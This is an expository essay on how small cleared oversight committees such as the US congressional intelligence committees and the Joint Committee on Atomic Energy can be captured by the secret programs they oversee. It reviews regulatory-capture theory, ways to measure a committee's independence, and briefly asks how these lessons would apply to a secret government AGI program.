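# Keeping Small Cleared Oversight Committees Independent of the Secret Programs They Oversee

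## Why secret programs are overseen by small committees

Through legislative oversight, a legislature checks how the executive branch spends public money and uses its legal powers. Most of this work happens in public, but legislatures usually hand oversight of secret programs to a cleared committee, a small group of members who may see classified information that other legislators normally do not. The United States Congress has two such committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI), created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI), created in 1977. Britain, Germany and Canada have similar bodies. Members of such a committee learn nearly everything they know about a program from the program itself, and they can discuss it with almost nobody else. Over time they may come to see the program as its managers do, which scholars of regulation call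 capture.

### What secrecy closes

An ordinary government department faces scrutiny from many sides. Its officials testify at public hearings, where committees can also call experts who are hostile to the department. Committees can subpoena documents, demanding them under threat of legal penalty. The legislature decides each year how much money the department gets and what it is for. Reporters build relationships with unhappy officials, and companies and campaign groups lobby legislators when a decision hurts them. People with a legal injury can sue, which can force the department to show its files to a judge.

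This system is strong largely because its parts pass information to one another. A newspaper story leads to a hearing, lawyers use testimony from the hearing in a lawsuit, and a lobby group reads the budget line by line and tells a friendly legislator which figure looks wrong. A legislator with a small staff and a dozen other subjects to follow can oversee a large department fairly well because other people do most of the monitoring.

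Secrecy limits the outside scrutiny that other government programs receive. A former deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee noted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* that reporters and watchdog groups cannot scrutinize intelligence agencies as they can the State Department or the Department of Energy. People cannot lobby against a program they have not heard of. In principle they can go to court, but someone who does not know that the government has spied on her has no basis for a claim, and many rulings of the special court for foreign-intelligence surveillance stay classified. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported that senators and rights groups accused the Trump administration of breaking the law by withholding one such opinion as a decision on the future of a major surveillance power approached.

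Congress keeps its usual tools for overseeing secret programs, but secrecy makes them less effective. Hearings are closed to the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's public calendar for January 7, 2026 has the entry "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters", and an outsider who reads it can't warn a senator that a witness is about to mislead her. Subpoenas work only for documents that someone suspects exist. Congress still approves the funding, but the public cannot see most of what it buys.

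### The American design since 1976

For the first three decades of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Congress barely used even these tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) reports that subcommittees of the Armed Services Committees were nominally responsible for oversight, but Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. The former SSCI official says CIA directors had old-boy understandings with a few senior senators, notably Richard Russell of Georgia, under which Congress asked few questions and directors volunteered little beyond their budget requests.

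Press reports ended the arrangement. In 1974 journalists exposed CIA surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and the agency's activities around elections in Chile also came to light. These disclosures came through leaks to outsiders rather than from the legislators who were supposed to oversee the agency. The next year each chamber set up a temporary investigating committee, one under Senator Frank Church and the other under Representative Otis Pike. Church said that a basic cause of the intelligence agencies' past "failures, inefficiencies and misdeeds" was their freedom from scrutiny by Congress.

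The Senate created SSCI on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22, according to Kaiser's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1978). The House created HPSCI by a resolution of July 14, 1977, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' current manual. Both committees are small, though they have grown. SSCI's founding resolution, reprinted with later amendments in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, caps the committee at fifteen members and reserves eight seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, which also have a stake in the subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Members* page for the 119th Congress (2025–27) lists seventeen voting members, nine from the majority and eight from the minority, plus four non-voting members. HPSCI's limit in the mid-1990s was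 sixteen, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* for the 104th Congress. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Members* page now lists twenty-seven, fifteen Republicans and twelve Democrats. Excluding SSCI's four non-voting members, the two committees seat 44 people in a Congress of about 540, counting non-voting delegates.

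SSCI can hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas, as other committees can. It also writes the bill that authorizes intelligence activities. Under section 12 of the founding resolution, the Senate may not appropriate funds for an activity of the CIA, the National Security Agency or the other intelligence agencies unless it has already passed a bill authorizing that activity, in the same or the preceding fiscal year. Kaiser called this combination of powers unique for a select committee, a type that Congress normally creates to investigate and report.

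The power has gaps because Section 12 exempts continuing resolutions, the stopgap bills with which Congress often keeps the government running, and because authorizing money does not provide it. Halchin and Kaiser (2012) pointed out in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* that the appropriations committees control funding for all the agencies, and that each intelligence committee has exclusive legislative authority over only two bodies, the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence agencies as a group. An agency that dislikes an SSCI decision may find more sympathy from another committee. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 called the structure "dysfunctional" in 2004 and proposed either creating a joint committee of both chambers or giving each intelligence committee the power to both authorize and appropriate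 money. Congress did neither. Some observers defend the overlap because involving more committees means that more legislators know something about intelligence, which is a fair point when so few do.

### "Fully and currently informed"

A budget power is of little use to a committee that does not know what it is funding, and Congress set up the flow of information in stages. In 1976 the Senate could only express its "sense" that agencies should keep SSCI "fully and currently informed", which had no legal force. President Jimmy Carter ordered the agencies to do so in January 1978. Congress then made this a legal duty in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 1981.

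The current text of the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* dates from 1991. It requires the President to ensure that both committees stay fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones, and that they receive prompt reports of any illegal activity. A companion section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires the DNI and the agency heads to give either committee any material on such activities that it requests for its work, including the legal basis for them.

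The statute requires that the committees be informed, but it explicitly does not require their approval before an activity starts. Agency heads must inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". However, the general provisions bar anyone from reading the law as permission to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. An agency can cite "due regard" to withhold something, and a committee can cite that bar in response, but neither section names anyone to settle the dispute or sets a penalty. For covert actions, the President may in extraordinary circumstances limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

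Congress has recently taken a more practical approach by making some intelligence funding depend on notification. Controlled access programs are intelligence programs with tighter limits on access than their classification alone would require. Under a 2022 law, an agency head may not establish one before notifying the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers, and the DNI must brief them on every such program at least twice a year. For programs that begin after its enactment, a December 2024 amendment also bars agencies from spending authorized intelligence funds until the notification has been received. Officials who might risk breaching a vague duty to inform Congress have more reason to comply when spending without notification is illegal.

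### Elected members, cleared staff

Members of Congress do not need security clearances. The Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains, and only an amendment can add another. By tradition, the government trusts people in constitutional positions with secrets. This protects the separation of powers, because an agency that could vet legislators could choose its own overseers.

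Eligibility does not guarantee access, however. What a member sees depends largely on committee assignments, which party leaders control, as ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) points out. Since the 104th Congress (1995–97), the House has required every representative to swear a secrecy oath before receiving classified information, but the Senate requires no such oath of senators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

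Staff, by contrast, need clearances that only a federal agency can grant. In the Senate, a senator or committee chair writes to the chamber's security office, which sends the application to an executive agency for a decision. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes these steps and reports its researchers' understanding that the agency also pays. The founding resolution gives SSCI some say, because it requires the committee's employees to have a clearance "as determined by such committee in consultation with" the DNI, but the executive still formally grants it. The staff who read the documents, draft the questions and notice what is missing from a briefing therefore depend on a decision by the branch they are checking.

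Outside the intelligence committees, few congressional staff can read classified material about secret programs. Each member's personal office may normally have two cleared employees, and in the House those employees may not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. POGO found that in April 2019 the Senate had 637 staff with active clearances, of whom 284 had top-secret clearance with SCI access, and that only 37 senators had any staff who could see SCI. Congress and the executive branch also disagree about who decides whether a person has a "need to know" a secret. Congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office, while the executive branch maintains that it belongs to the agency where the information originated.

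### The bargain

Each additional person who knows a secret may leak it, carelessly or on purpose, and an agency that fears leaks will tell its overseers less. The former SSCI official writes that distrust of Congress runs deep in the intelligence agencies, where many people assume that legislators cannot keep secrets or will misuse them for political ends. A legislature may learn more by confining secrets to a few members who follow strict rules than by letting every member ask for them.

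The strength of the argument depends on how many people already know about the program. More than four million people held US clearances in October 2017, by POGO's count, and 1.19 million had access to top-secret information. Adding every member of Congress to the top-secret group would have enlarged it by less than 0.05 percent. When tens of thousands of employees and contractors already know about a program, the worry about a few hundred legislators seems weak. It is stronger when only a few hundred people know, and legislators, unlike most analysts, do spend their days among reporters and have rivals to embarrass.

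Keeping the circle small means that few people can object to a secret program, and those few can object only to each other. Under SSCI's rules, a member who believes the public should know something may demand a committee vote, which must take place within five days. If the committee votes to disclose classified material that the executive wants to keep secret, it notifies the Senate's two leaders and the President and waits another five days. If the President objects personally and in writing, certifying that the harm outweighs any public interest, the committee or the two leaders together may take the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in the open without further debate. A lone dissenter loses at the first vote. If she discloses the material anyway, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate, and it can recommend censure, removal from the committee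 or expulsion.

In its written views on the resolution, the CIA welcomed the provisions against unauthorized disclosure by members and staff. It also said that the committee could be "a powerful defender" once it knew intelligence programs thoroughly.

That expectation was reasonable, because the bargain makes a committee dependent on the program for information, for access and for its members' standing among their colleagues. The dependence is clearest for information. SSCI began with about thirty staff to oversee agencies, the three most important of which employed tens of thousands of people. The former SSCI official lists ways agencies could frustrate such a small group (obfuscation, concealment, delay, even deception) and concludes that the staff could achieve nothing without some cooperation, which they had to earn. This gave the staff a reason to limit their disputes with the agencies.

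Control over access gives the executive another kind of leverage over a committee. Executive officials decide, for the most part, what is classified and how tightly to restrict it, and they clear the staff. They also know which members have been discreet. If a committee gets a reputation for leaking, or if officials can accuse it of leaking, they may shorten its briefings and notify only its leaders.

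A committee member's standing with colleagues is harder to observe, and it may matter most. An agriculture committee member persuades colleagues with facts they can check, while an intelligence committee member relies on having seen information they have not, which the agencies supply. When the press attacked an agency, the former SSCI official recalls, the committees could defend it "by authoritatively rebutting the latest conspiracy theory or alleged scandal". Such a rebuttal raises the committee's authority along with the agency's. Admitting that a program had gone badly wrong would lower both, since colleagues would ask why the committee had authorized it year after year.

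The same official regards the close relationship of the 1980s as an achievement, and his argument deserves weight. He credits it to nonpartisan leaders, expert staff and agency chiefs who saw that hostility would be foolish. He reports that when the committees expressed strong reservations about a covert action, the executive almost always dropped or greatly changed it. He even thinks the SSCI of those years would probably have detected the September 11 plot, though nobody can test that claim and he is judging his own committee's best period. But a committee cannot oversee agencies that tell it nothing, so a useful standard of independence has to account for its need for their cooperation. Adversarial oversight here means independently testing what a program's managers claim and being willing to refuse, expose or defund the program, which a committee can do without hostility.

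The House Intelligence Committee's *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence Adopts 119th Congress Rules* (2025) quotes a promise that members will both ensure that the agencies meet their objectives and protect against abuses of the agencies' powerful tools. Members who spend most of their time on the first task, among people they come to respect, must keep enough distance from them to do the second.

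All this would matter more if a government ran or directed a secret program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Secrecy could shut out the press and the outside experts who might tell a committee that a safety claim was wrong. The statutory duty to inform covers intelligence activities, and a research program might not count as one. Legislatures have tried limits on members' terms, rights for the minority, staff who answer to individual members, wider briefing, bans on conflicts of interest and protection from executive pressure. Which of these rules have kept a small cleared committee independent of the program it oversees, and would they be enough if that program were building AGI?

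## What capture is and how it can be detected

The idea of capture comes from the study of agencies that regulate business. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only one interested lawyer's prediction. Claims that intelligence committees have been captured often rest on similarly weak evidence.

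### Theories of capture

The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on Olney's letter for *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes a life cycle of regulators. Public anger at an industry leads the legislature to create a commission, which starts out eager to enforce the law. The public then loses interest, while the industry keeps dealing with the commission every day. Eventually the commission comes to protect the industry.

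The record of SSCI and HPSCI is less regular than this theory predicts. They should have been toughest just after the scandals of the 1970s and softer ever since. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), by Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Church Committee, divides the years after 1974 into an uneasy partnership (1975–86), distrust (1987–91), partisan advocacy (1992–2001) and acquiescence after the September 11 attacks. The distrust followed the Iran-contra affair, in which White House staff secretly financed rebels in Nicaragua, partly with proceeds from arms sales to Iran, despite limits that Congress had set. An aging committee can evidently become suspicious again, but in this case it took a scandal.

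The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation, because a government can subsidize them and keep competitors out, and that they offer politicians votes and money in return. A secret program also gains from a friendly committee, which can protect its budget and vouch for it to other legislators. It is less obvious what the members get in return. Zegart (2011), in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that "No member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving. Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects is also flawed here, because a program benefits from its committee's approval whether or not it deserves it.

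Carpenter and Moss set a more demanding standard. They define capture as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest (Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the definition in slightly shortened form). To show that an agency had captured its committee, an investigator would need to establish what the public interest required, that the committee's decisions kept departing from it in the agency's favor, and that the agency worked to bring this about.

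Capture is difficult to prove. A covert action that ends badly may have been a reasonable risk, just as, in Kwak's example, a football team that fails on fourth down may have been right to try. Congress may also reauthorize a secret program every year for reasons other than capture. Carpenter and Moss criticize an economist for attributing the survival of a workplace rule on cotton dust to large firms' interest in keeping out new ones, when inertia or public support could also explain it.

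Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation do more harm than good, from weak capture, which makes it less useful than it could be. They suspect strong capture is far less common. A weakly captured committee needs repair, but a strongly captured one may be worse than no committee, because other legislators rely on its assurances and stop asking questions.

Kwak himself focuses on cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook without any bribe or promise of a job. He identified three mechanisms, which ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, summarizes in his words. Regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their social networks.

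Each mechanism has a plain equivalent in a cleared committee:

- **Identity.** Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–11 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency, according to Zegart, so most members learn the subject from the agencies. Former SSCI chairman Bob Graham said that learning the basics took half of an eight-year term. A member who spends four years acquiring the agencies' vocabulary and sense of danger may come to think of herself as one of the professionals.
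- **Status.** The agencies have operational experience and access to the president. A legislator who wants the professionals to regard her as serious has a reason to avoid questions that they would consider naive.
- **Relationships.** Lee Hamilton, a former HPSCI chairman, recalled that the agencies invite overseers to the CIA, "give them a nice dinner, court them, seduce them". The mechanism also works in reverse. Johnson reports that Senator Richard Shelby became a vigorous overseer after CIA director George Tenet failed to invite him to the naming ceremony for the agency's headquarters.

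An agency can also exploit a committee's limited time. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of "information capture", in which interest groups overwhelm regulators with complex material. Johnson writes that during the Church Committee's investigation, a Defense Department truck delivered enough documents to occupy the staff for weeks, and none of them was useful.

Philip Selznick described a different process in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the South. The agency brought established farm institutions into its work to reduce local opposition. Selznick called this co-optation, which means absorbing outsiders into an organization's leadership or decision-making to avert a threat. He distinguished arrangements that share real power from those that share only the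 responsibility for power. In the Tennessee Valley, the farm institutions gained real power and changed the agency's policies.

A secret briefing can make overseers share responsibility for an operation without giving them power over it. Johnson describes CIA directors who told the committee chair about an operation in private, then counted on the chair's support if it failed and the other members asked why nobody had told them. The chair could do little to change the operation but could no longer claim ignorance. Even a hostile chair is vulnerable, because the tactic doesn't require a shared outlook.

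### Where the comparison with regulators fails

Kwak notes in a footnote that his concepts could apply to government actors other than regulatory agencies, but some parts of the theory fit intelligence agencies poorly. Competition gives businesses a motive to capture a regulator and gives their rivals a motive to complain about it. Intelligence agencies also compete with one another for money, but a rival agency cannot sue over a secret decision, and it depends on the same committee.

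The lack of a public record is a bigger problem for anyone trying to detect capture. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, proposed to exempt national banks from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and Kwak reports that the vast majority, excluding form letters, opposed the proposal. The regulator still kept the proposal's central provision. Anyone can compare the letters with the final rule and judge whose arguments the regulator accepted. A cleared committee receives no public comments on a secret program, and it publishes few of its reasons.

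Members of Congress also differ from appointed regulators in that voters elect them and can remove them. This should make them harder to capture, but voters cannot punish conduct they cannot see. The committees' staff are more like regulators. Johnson found that a majority of the staff on both committees had earlier careers in the secret agencies, and that a remarkable number took agency jobs after leaving, including Tenet. He also saw an advantage in employing former insiders, who can often tell when an old colleague is giving a misleading account.

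### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided congressional oversight into two kinds. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping to deter them. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain, and seek remedies from the agencies, the courts or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress generally preferred fire alarms and defended the choice as sensible, because it saves legislators time and gets them credit for solving problems that voters care about.

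Fire alarms depend on outsiders, and secrecy keeps most outsiders uninformed. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, cite Graham's example of an alarm that worked, in which Congress learned from *Washington Post* reporters about the poor care of wounded soldiers at Walter Reed, an army hospital. The minority party, usually the loudest critic of a president's mistakes, cannot use secret material to stir up public pressure. Employees can report abuses to the committees, but Representative Rush Holt remarked that whistleblowing "is not a respected tradition" in the agencies. Grossman and Simon conclude that leaks to the press are among the most important alarms left.

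Congress therefore has to patrol secret programs much more than other programs. By one measure it has, since Johnson counted about three years of intense, scandal-driven investigation between 1975 and 2003, compared with twenty-eight years of routine policing. That count may overstate the committees' diligence, because he also says the policing depended on a few motivated members. His *Spy Watching* (2018) concludes that the committees work most reliably as firefighters and only rarely as policemen. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (2018), a review by the former CIA officer Slick, summarizes the book's "shock theory". A scandal with sustained press coverage brings a short, well-publicized investigation, followed by a period of intense patrolling. Attention then drifts until the next scandal. Johnson acknowledges that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about electronic surveillance were an exception,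 because they filled front pages for months but led to only modest legislation.

Johnson also sorted overseers into four types in the abstract of *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975* (2008). "Ostriches" leave intelligence to the executive, "cheerleaders" promote the agencies and their budgets, "lemon-suckers" consistently find fault, and "guardians" support the agencies while persistently examining their budgets and operations. He considered most lawmakers since 1975 cheerleaders and thought guardians best fit democratic theory. Members can change type. Edward Boland, HPSCI's first chairman, began as a cheerleader, became a guardian, and ended as a lemon-sucker who sponsored the ban on spending for covert action in Nicaragua.

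The types describe behavior as one experienced scholar judges it, not the motives behind it. A cheerleader might be captured, or might support a program for other reasons.

### Four conditions that look alike

A committee that asks few questions and approves whatever an agency proposes may be captured by the agency, loyal to the president's party, neglecting its work, or sincerely in agreement. Outsiders see much the same behavior in each case, but the remedies differ. Rotating members off the committee might weaken their ties to an agency but would do nothing about party loyalty.

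If party loyalty explains how members treat an agency, their behavior should vary with elections. Research on Congress has generally found more oversight when the president's opponents control a chamber. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath 2016) finds that committees also investigate vigorously when a friendly president has just replaced an opponent, in order to revisit the opponent's policies. Comparing the same members before and after the White House changes hands can therefore help distinguish capture from party loyalty. A captured member would defend the agency under either president, while a partisan would change sides.

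Real cases can fit both partisanship and capture. Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired HPSCI, attacked the Clinton administration and then became an advocate under George W. Bush. The change looks partisan, but he had criticized the Clinton administration for neglecting intelligence, so he was on the agencies' side both times. Johnson adds that HPSCI's reports under Goss were often hard-hitting, which fits neither explanation well.

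**Neglect** follows from the electoral incentives that Zegart describes. Voters rarely think about intelligence, and members cannot tell voters about their committee work. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Farm interests cluster in particular states and reward legislators who learn about farming, but no state has a comparable concentration of intelligence interests. Powerful legislators have also become less common on the committees. In 1987, 73 percent of SSCI's members also held top leadership posts in the Senate, compared with 33 percent in 2007. Term limits reinforced the pattern by moving members off just as they learned the subject. Between 1975 and 2008, only 15 percent of SSCI's members served ten years or more, half the share on the Senate's armed services and banking committees.

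Neglectful members skip hearings and leave documents unread, whereas captured members may work hard and defend the program energetically. Johnson found that on average about a third of members attended routine public hearings on intelligence between 1975 and 1990, though many more came when there was a scandal. An HPSCI staff director later put attendance on his committee at 70 percent. A staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of the members came in to read classified material. In 1973, before either committee existed, CIA director James Schlesinger tried to brief Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer, on operations abroad, and Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

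Sincere agreement is the hardest thing to tell apart from capture. McGrath (2012) analyzed hearings in both chambers from 1947 to 2006 and found that committees hold oversight hearings mainly when they and the agency have different policy preferences. A committee that holds few hearings may simply agree with the agency. Kwak had the same problem in his research on financial regulators, and wrote in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

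It helps to know what members believed before they joined, since a hawk who already admired the CIA was not converted by it. Another test is whether a member changes her mind when the evidence turns against a program. This test often fails for a cleared committee because nearly all the evidence comes from the program, so even an open-minded member would seldom see facts that ought to change her mind. How a committee reached its view is therefore more informative than the view itself. Relevant evidence includes whether it questioned witnesses under oath, read the underlying documents and consulted anyone the agency did not suggest.

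Johnson thinks capture by the agencies matters less than a general belief among members, especially Republicans, that Congress should defer to the executive on national security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has called the intelligence committees "too easily co-opted" and wants other committees to oversee intelligence as well. Nobody has measured whether capture or deference matters more, and members inclined to defer are presumably also easier for the agencies to win over.

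### What investigators can count

Hearings are the usual measure of oversight. Zegart counted those of fifteen House and Senate committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, and the intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including classified ones, while the House energy committee held 77, the government oversight committee 91 and the foreign affairs committee 104. Zegart also found that the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year between 1985 and 2005, compared with 118 for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and 241 for the Commerce Committee.

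The bill counts are weak evidence because SSCI's jurisdiction is narrow and a single annual authorization bill can cover most of it. The hearing counts are more informative, but either neglect or agreement could explain why they are low. They also omit other forms of oversight. When political scientist Joel Aberbach ranked the oversight methods that congressional committees used, contact between staff and agency personnel came first and hearings came third. Officials may also drop a plan because they fear a hearing, which Zegart calls anticipatory oversight. To an outsider, this looks like no oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that most research still examines only one form of oversight, usually hearings.

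The content of oversight hearings matters as much as their number. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, read transcripts from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce for 1969 to 2018. From the late 1980s, its oversight hearings focused less and less on what officials were doing and more on policy in general, and a simple count of hearings would have missed much of this change. Researchers cannot read transcripts of closed intelligence hearings, and E-International Relations points out that some of these are really briefings at which only the government presents its case. Johnson compared "softball" with "hardball" questioning in the public intelligence hearings of 1975 to 1990. He found that members asked mostly friendly questions except during scandals, when a majority turned tough.

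Other measures come closer to independence itself, though each has a blind spot.

| Measure | Sign of independence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget changes | The committee cuts or sets conditions on a program against the agency's wishes | Most figures are secret, and another committee may restore the money |
| Refusals | An agency drops an activity after the committee objects | Plans that officials abandon because they expect an objection |
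| Investigations begun | The committee opens an inquiry before the press reports a problem | Quiet inquiries; inquiries meant to embarrass the other party's president |
| Dissents | Members vote or write against a program, including members of the president's party | Private objections; unanimous votes that follow a real argument |
| Disclosures forced | The executive releases information because the committee insisted | Cases where secrecy was justified |
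| First discovery | The committee finds an abuse before outsiders do | Abuses it prevented, and those that nobody has found |

A final budget can make it look as if an oversight committee approved a program it tried to kill. SSCI voted twice, with support from both parties, to kill a satellite program, but the appropriations committees overruled SSCI. The public learned this in 2004 because Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, SSCI's vice chairman, objected on the Senate floor. The *New York Times* reported that the program's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

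A committee's tolerance of late reports can also be a sign of capture. On May 1, 2002, the intelligence agencies owed HPSCI 87 reports, and 92 percent were late. Johnson concedes that 87 reports is too many, but a committee that tolerates so high a rate of late reports is not using the leverage it has.

The most damaging evidence against the committees is that the press exposed major abuses first. Reporters uncovered the domestic spying that led Congress to create the committees. When rumors of the Iran-contra operation reached the committees' leaders, White House staff denied them in person. Hamilton, whom Johnson classes as a guardian, believed the denials, and a Middle Eastern newspaper broke the story in 1986. Johnson concludes that overseers should put such officials under oath and check the rumors anyway. The press was first again in 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed warrantless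 surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). By June 2006 the Senate Judiciary Committee had held several public hearings on that program and SSCI had held none, according to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken* (2006).

However, the committees sometimes knew about the program in question. For example, they had received detailed briefings on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records for years before Snowden disclosed it. In such a case it makes more sense to ask who first objected, and whether an objection inside the committee could have had any effect.

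### The argument for partnership

Some experienced people think a committee should be mainly a knowledgeable supporter. HPSCI argued in a 1996 report, which Zegart quotes, that intelligence has "no natural advocates in the public at large" and can hope for basic support only from the executive and its congressional overseers. CIA director Leon Panetta said in 2009 that Congress should oversee the agency's operations and also share responsibility for giving it the resources to protect the country. On this view, a committee is like a company's board of directors, which knows the business, wants it to succeed and corrects its managers mostly in private.

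There are good reasons for an oversight committee to support the programs it oversees. Zegart's interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff identified four accepted purposes of oversight: ensuring legal compliance, setting strategic direction, improving programs, and informing the public about the value of intelligence. Advocacy is also normal elsewhere in Congress. Aberbach found that most oversight takes place in a generally supportive setting, and agriculture committees, for example, are expected to favor farm programs. The Congressional Research Service credits the intelligence committees with a more structured, routine relationship with the agencies and with legislation that many agree has generally improved the agencies' performance. The earlier Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went further and promoted the nuclear program it oversaw.

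Farm programs have loud opponents, but a secret program has hardly any. If its committee is also its advocate, perhaps nobody is left to argue the other side. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, later told a House committee that the intelligence committees "could have been more rigorous" with him and that probing questions would have helped. Hamilton says overseers should be both "partners and critics".

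A committee's partnership with the agencies also depends on public trust in the committee. *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses the phone-records program as a case in which closed oversight worked as designed. Judges of the foreign-intelligence surveillance court had repeatedly approved the collection, and the committees knew about it. The public's reaction in 2013 surprised intelligence insiders. The overseers' approval did not reassure people who could not see what the overseers had asked, and the committees lost credibility along with the program.

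## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as partner of the program it oversaw

The closest American precedent for overseeing a secret technical program is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977. Its legal powers were broader than those of SSCI or HPSCI, and its members used them mainly to expand the program.

### How the committee got its powers

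During the Second World War, Congress barely oversaw the atomic bomb project. The executive branch hid the money in several agencies' budgets, and four committee chairmen, two from each chamber, approved it. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the joint committee for a 1961 report and for the book *Government of the Atom* (1963), thought this arrangement might have been the model for the committee because it had kept the project secret. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* draws heavily on their work.

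After Hiroshima, legislators argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut won the argument with a bill that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five members in the executive branch and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Many in Congress were uneasy about the AEC. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described colleagues "torn" between distaste for its "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security. A strong committee may have eased that worry, though legislators in both chambers said little about the committee during floor debate on the bill.

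The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. It sent the committee every bill that dealt primarily with atomic energy and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress reused thirty years later for the intelligence committees. The committee could issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and use the staff of government departments. Its own staff averaged about twenty, although Congress had just limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees.

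The Joint Committee gained more powers over time. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain proposals to the committee and wait thirty days before acting, which gave Congress time to block them. The first proposals covered were exchanges of secret data with other countries. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to keep the committee informed, and let the committee classify information itself. Between 1954 and 1963 Congress gradually extended a requirement for regular authorization to all of the AEC's work. The committee wrote the authorization bills, and its own members negotiated the compromise when the two chambers passed different versions. Only four of the annual bills between 1958 and 1977 needed a conference.

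Green and Rosenthal called the Joint Committee "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". Its legal powers do not fully explain its influence, because it already had most of them from 1947 to 1949, when it was fairly passive. Green and Rosenthal found that its role changed markedly in late 1949, when it began to press the "willing but cautious" Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to expand.

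### Pressure for the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that the United States should respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a far more powerful weapon that would use nuclear fusion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, opposed the idea, as did other members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists. Opponents doubted that the military needed such a weapon, that building one was moral, and that anyone knew how to do it.

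The joint committee's leaders took Teller's side on the hydrogen bomb. Truman learned from a memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*, that a subcommittee had visited Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned "with enthusiasm for an immediate program, at highest priority". McMahon answered opponents of a "crash" effort in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. In January 1950 Truman ordered the AEC to continue work on the weapon.

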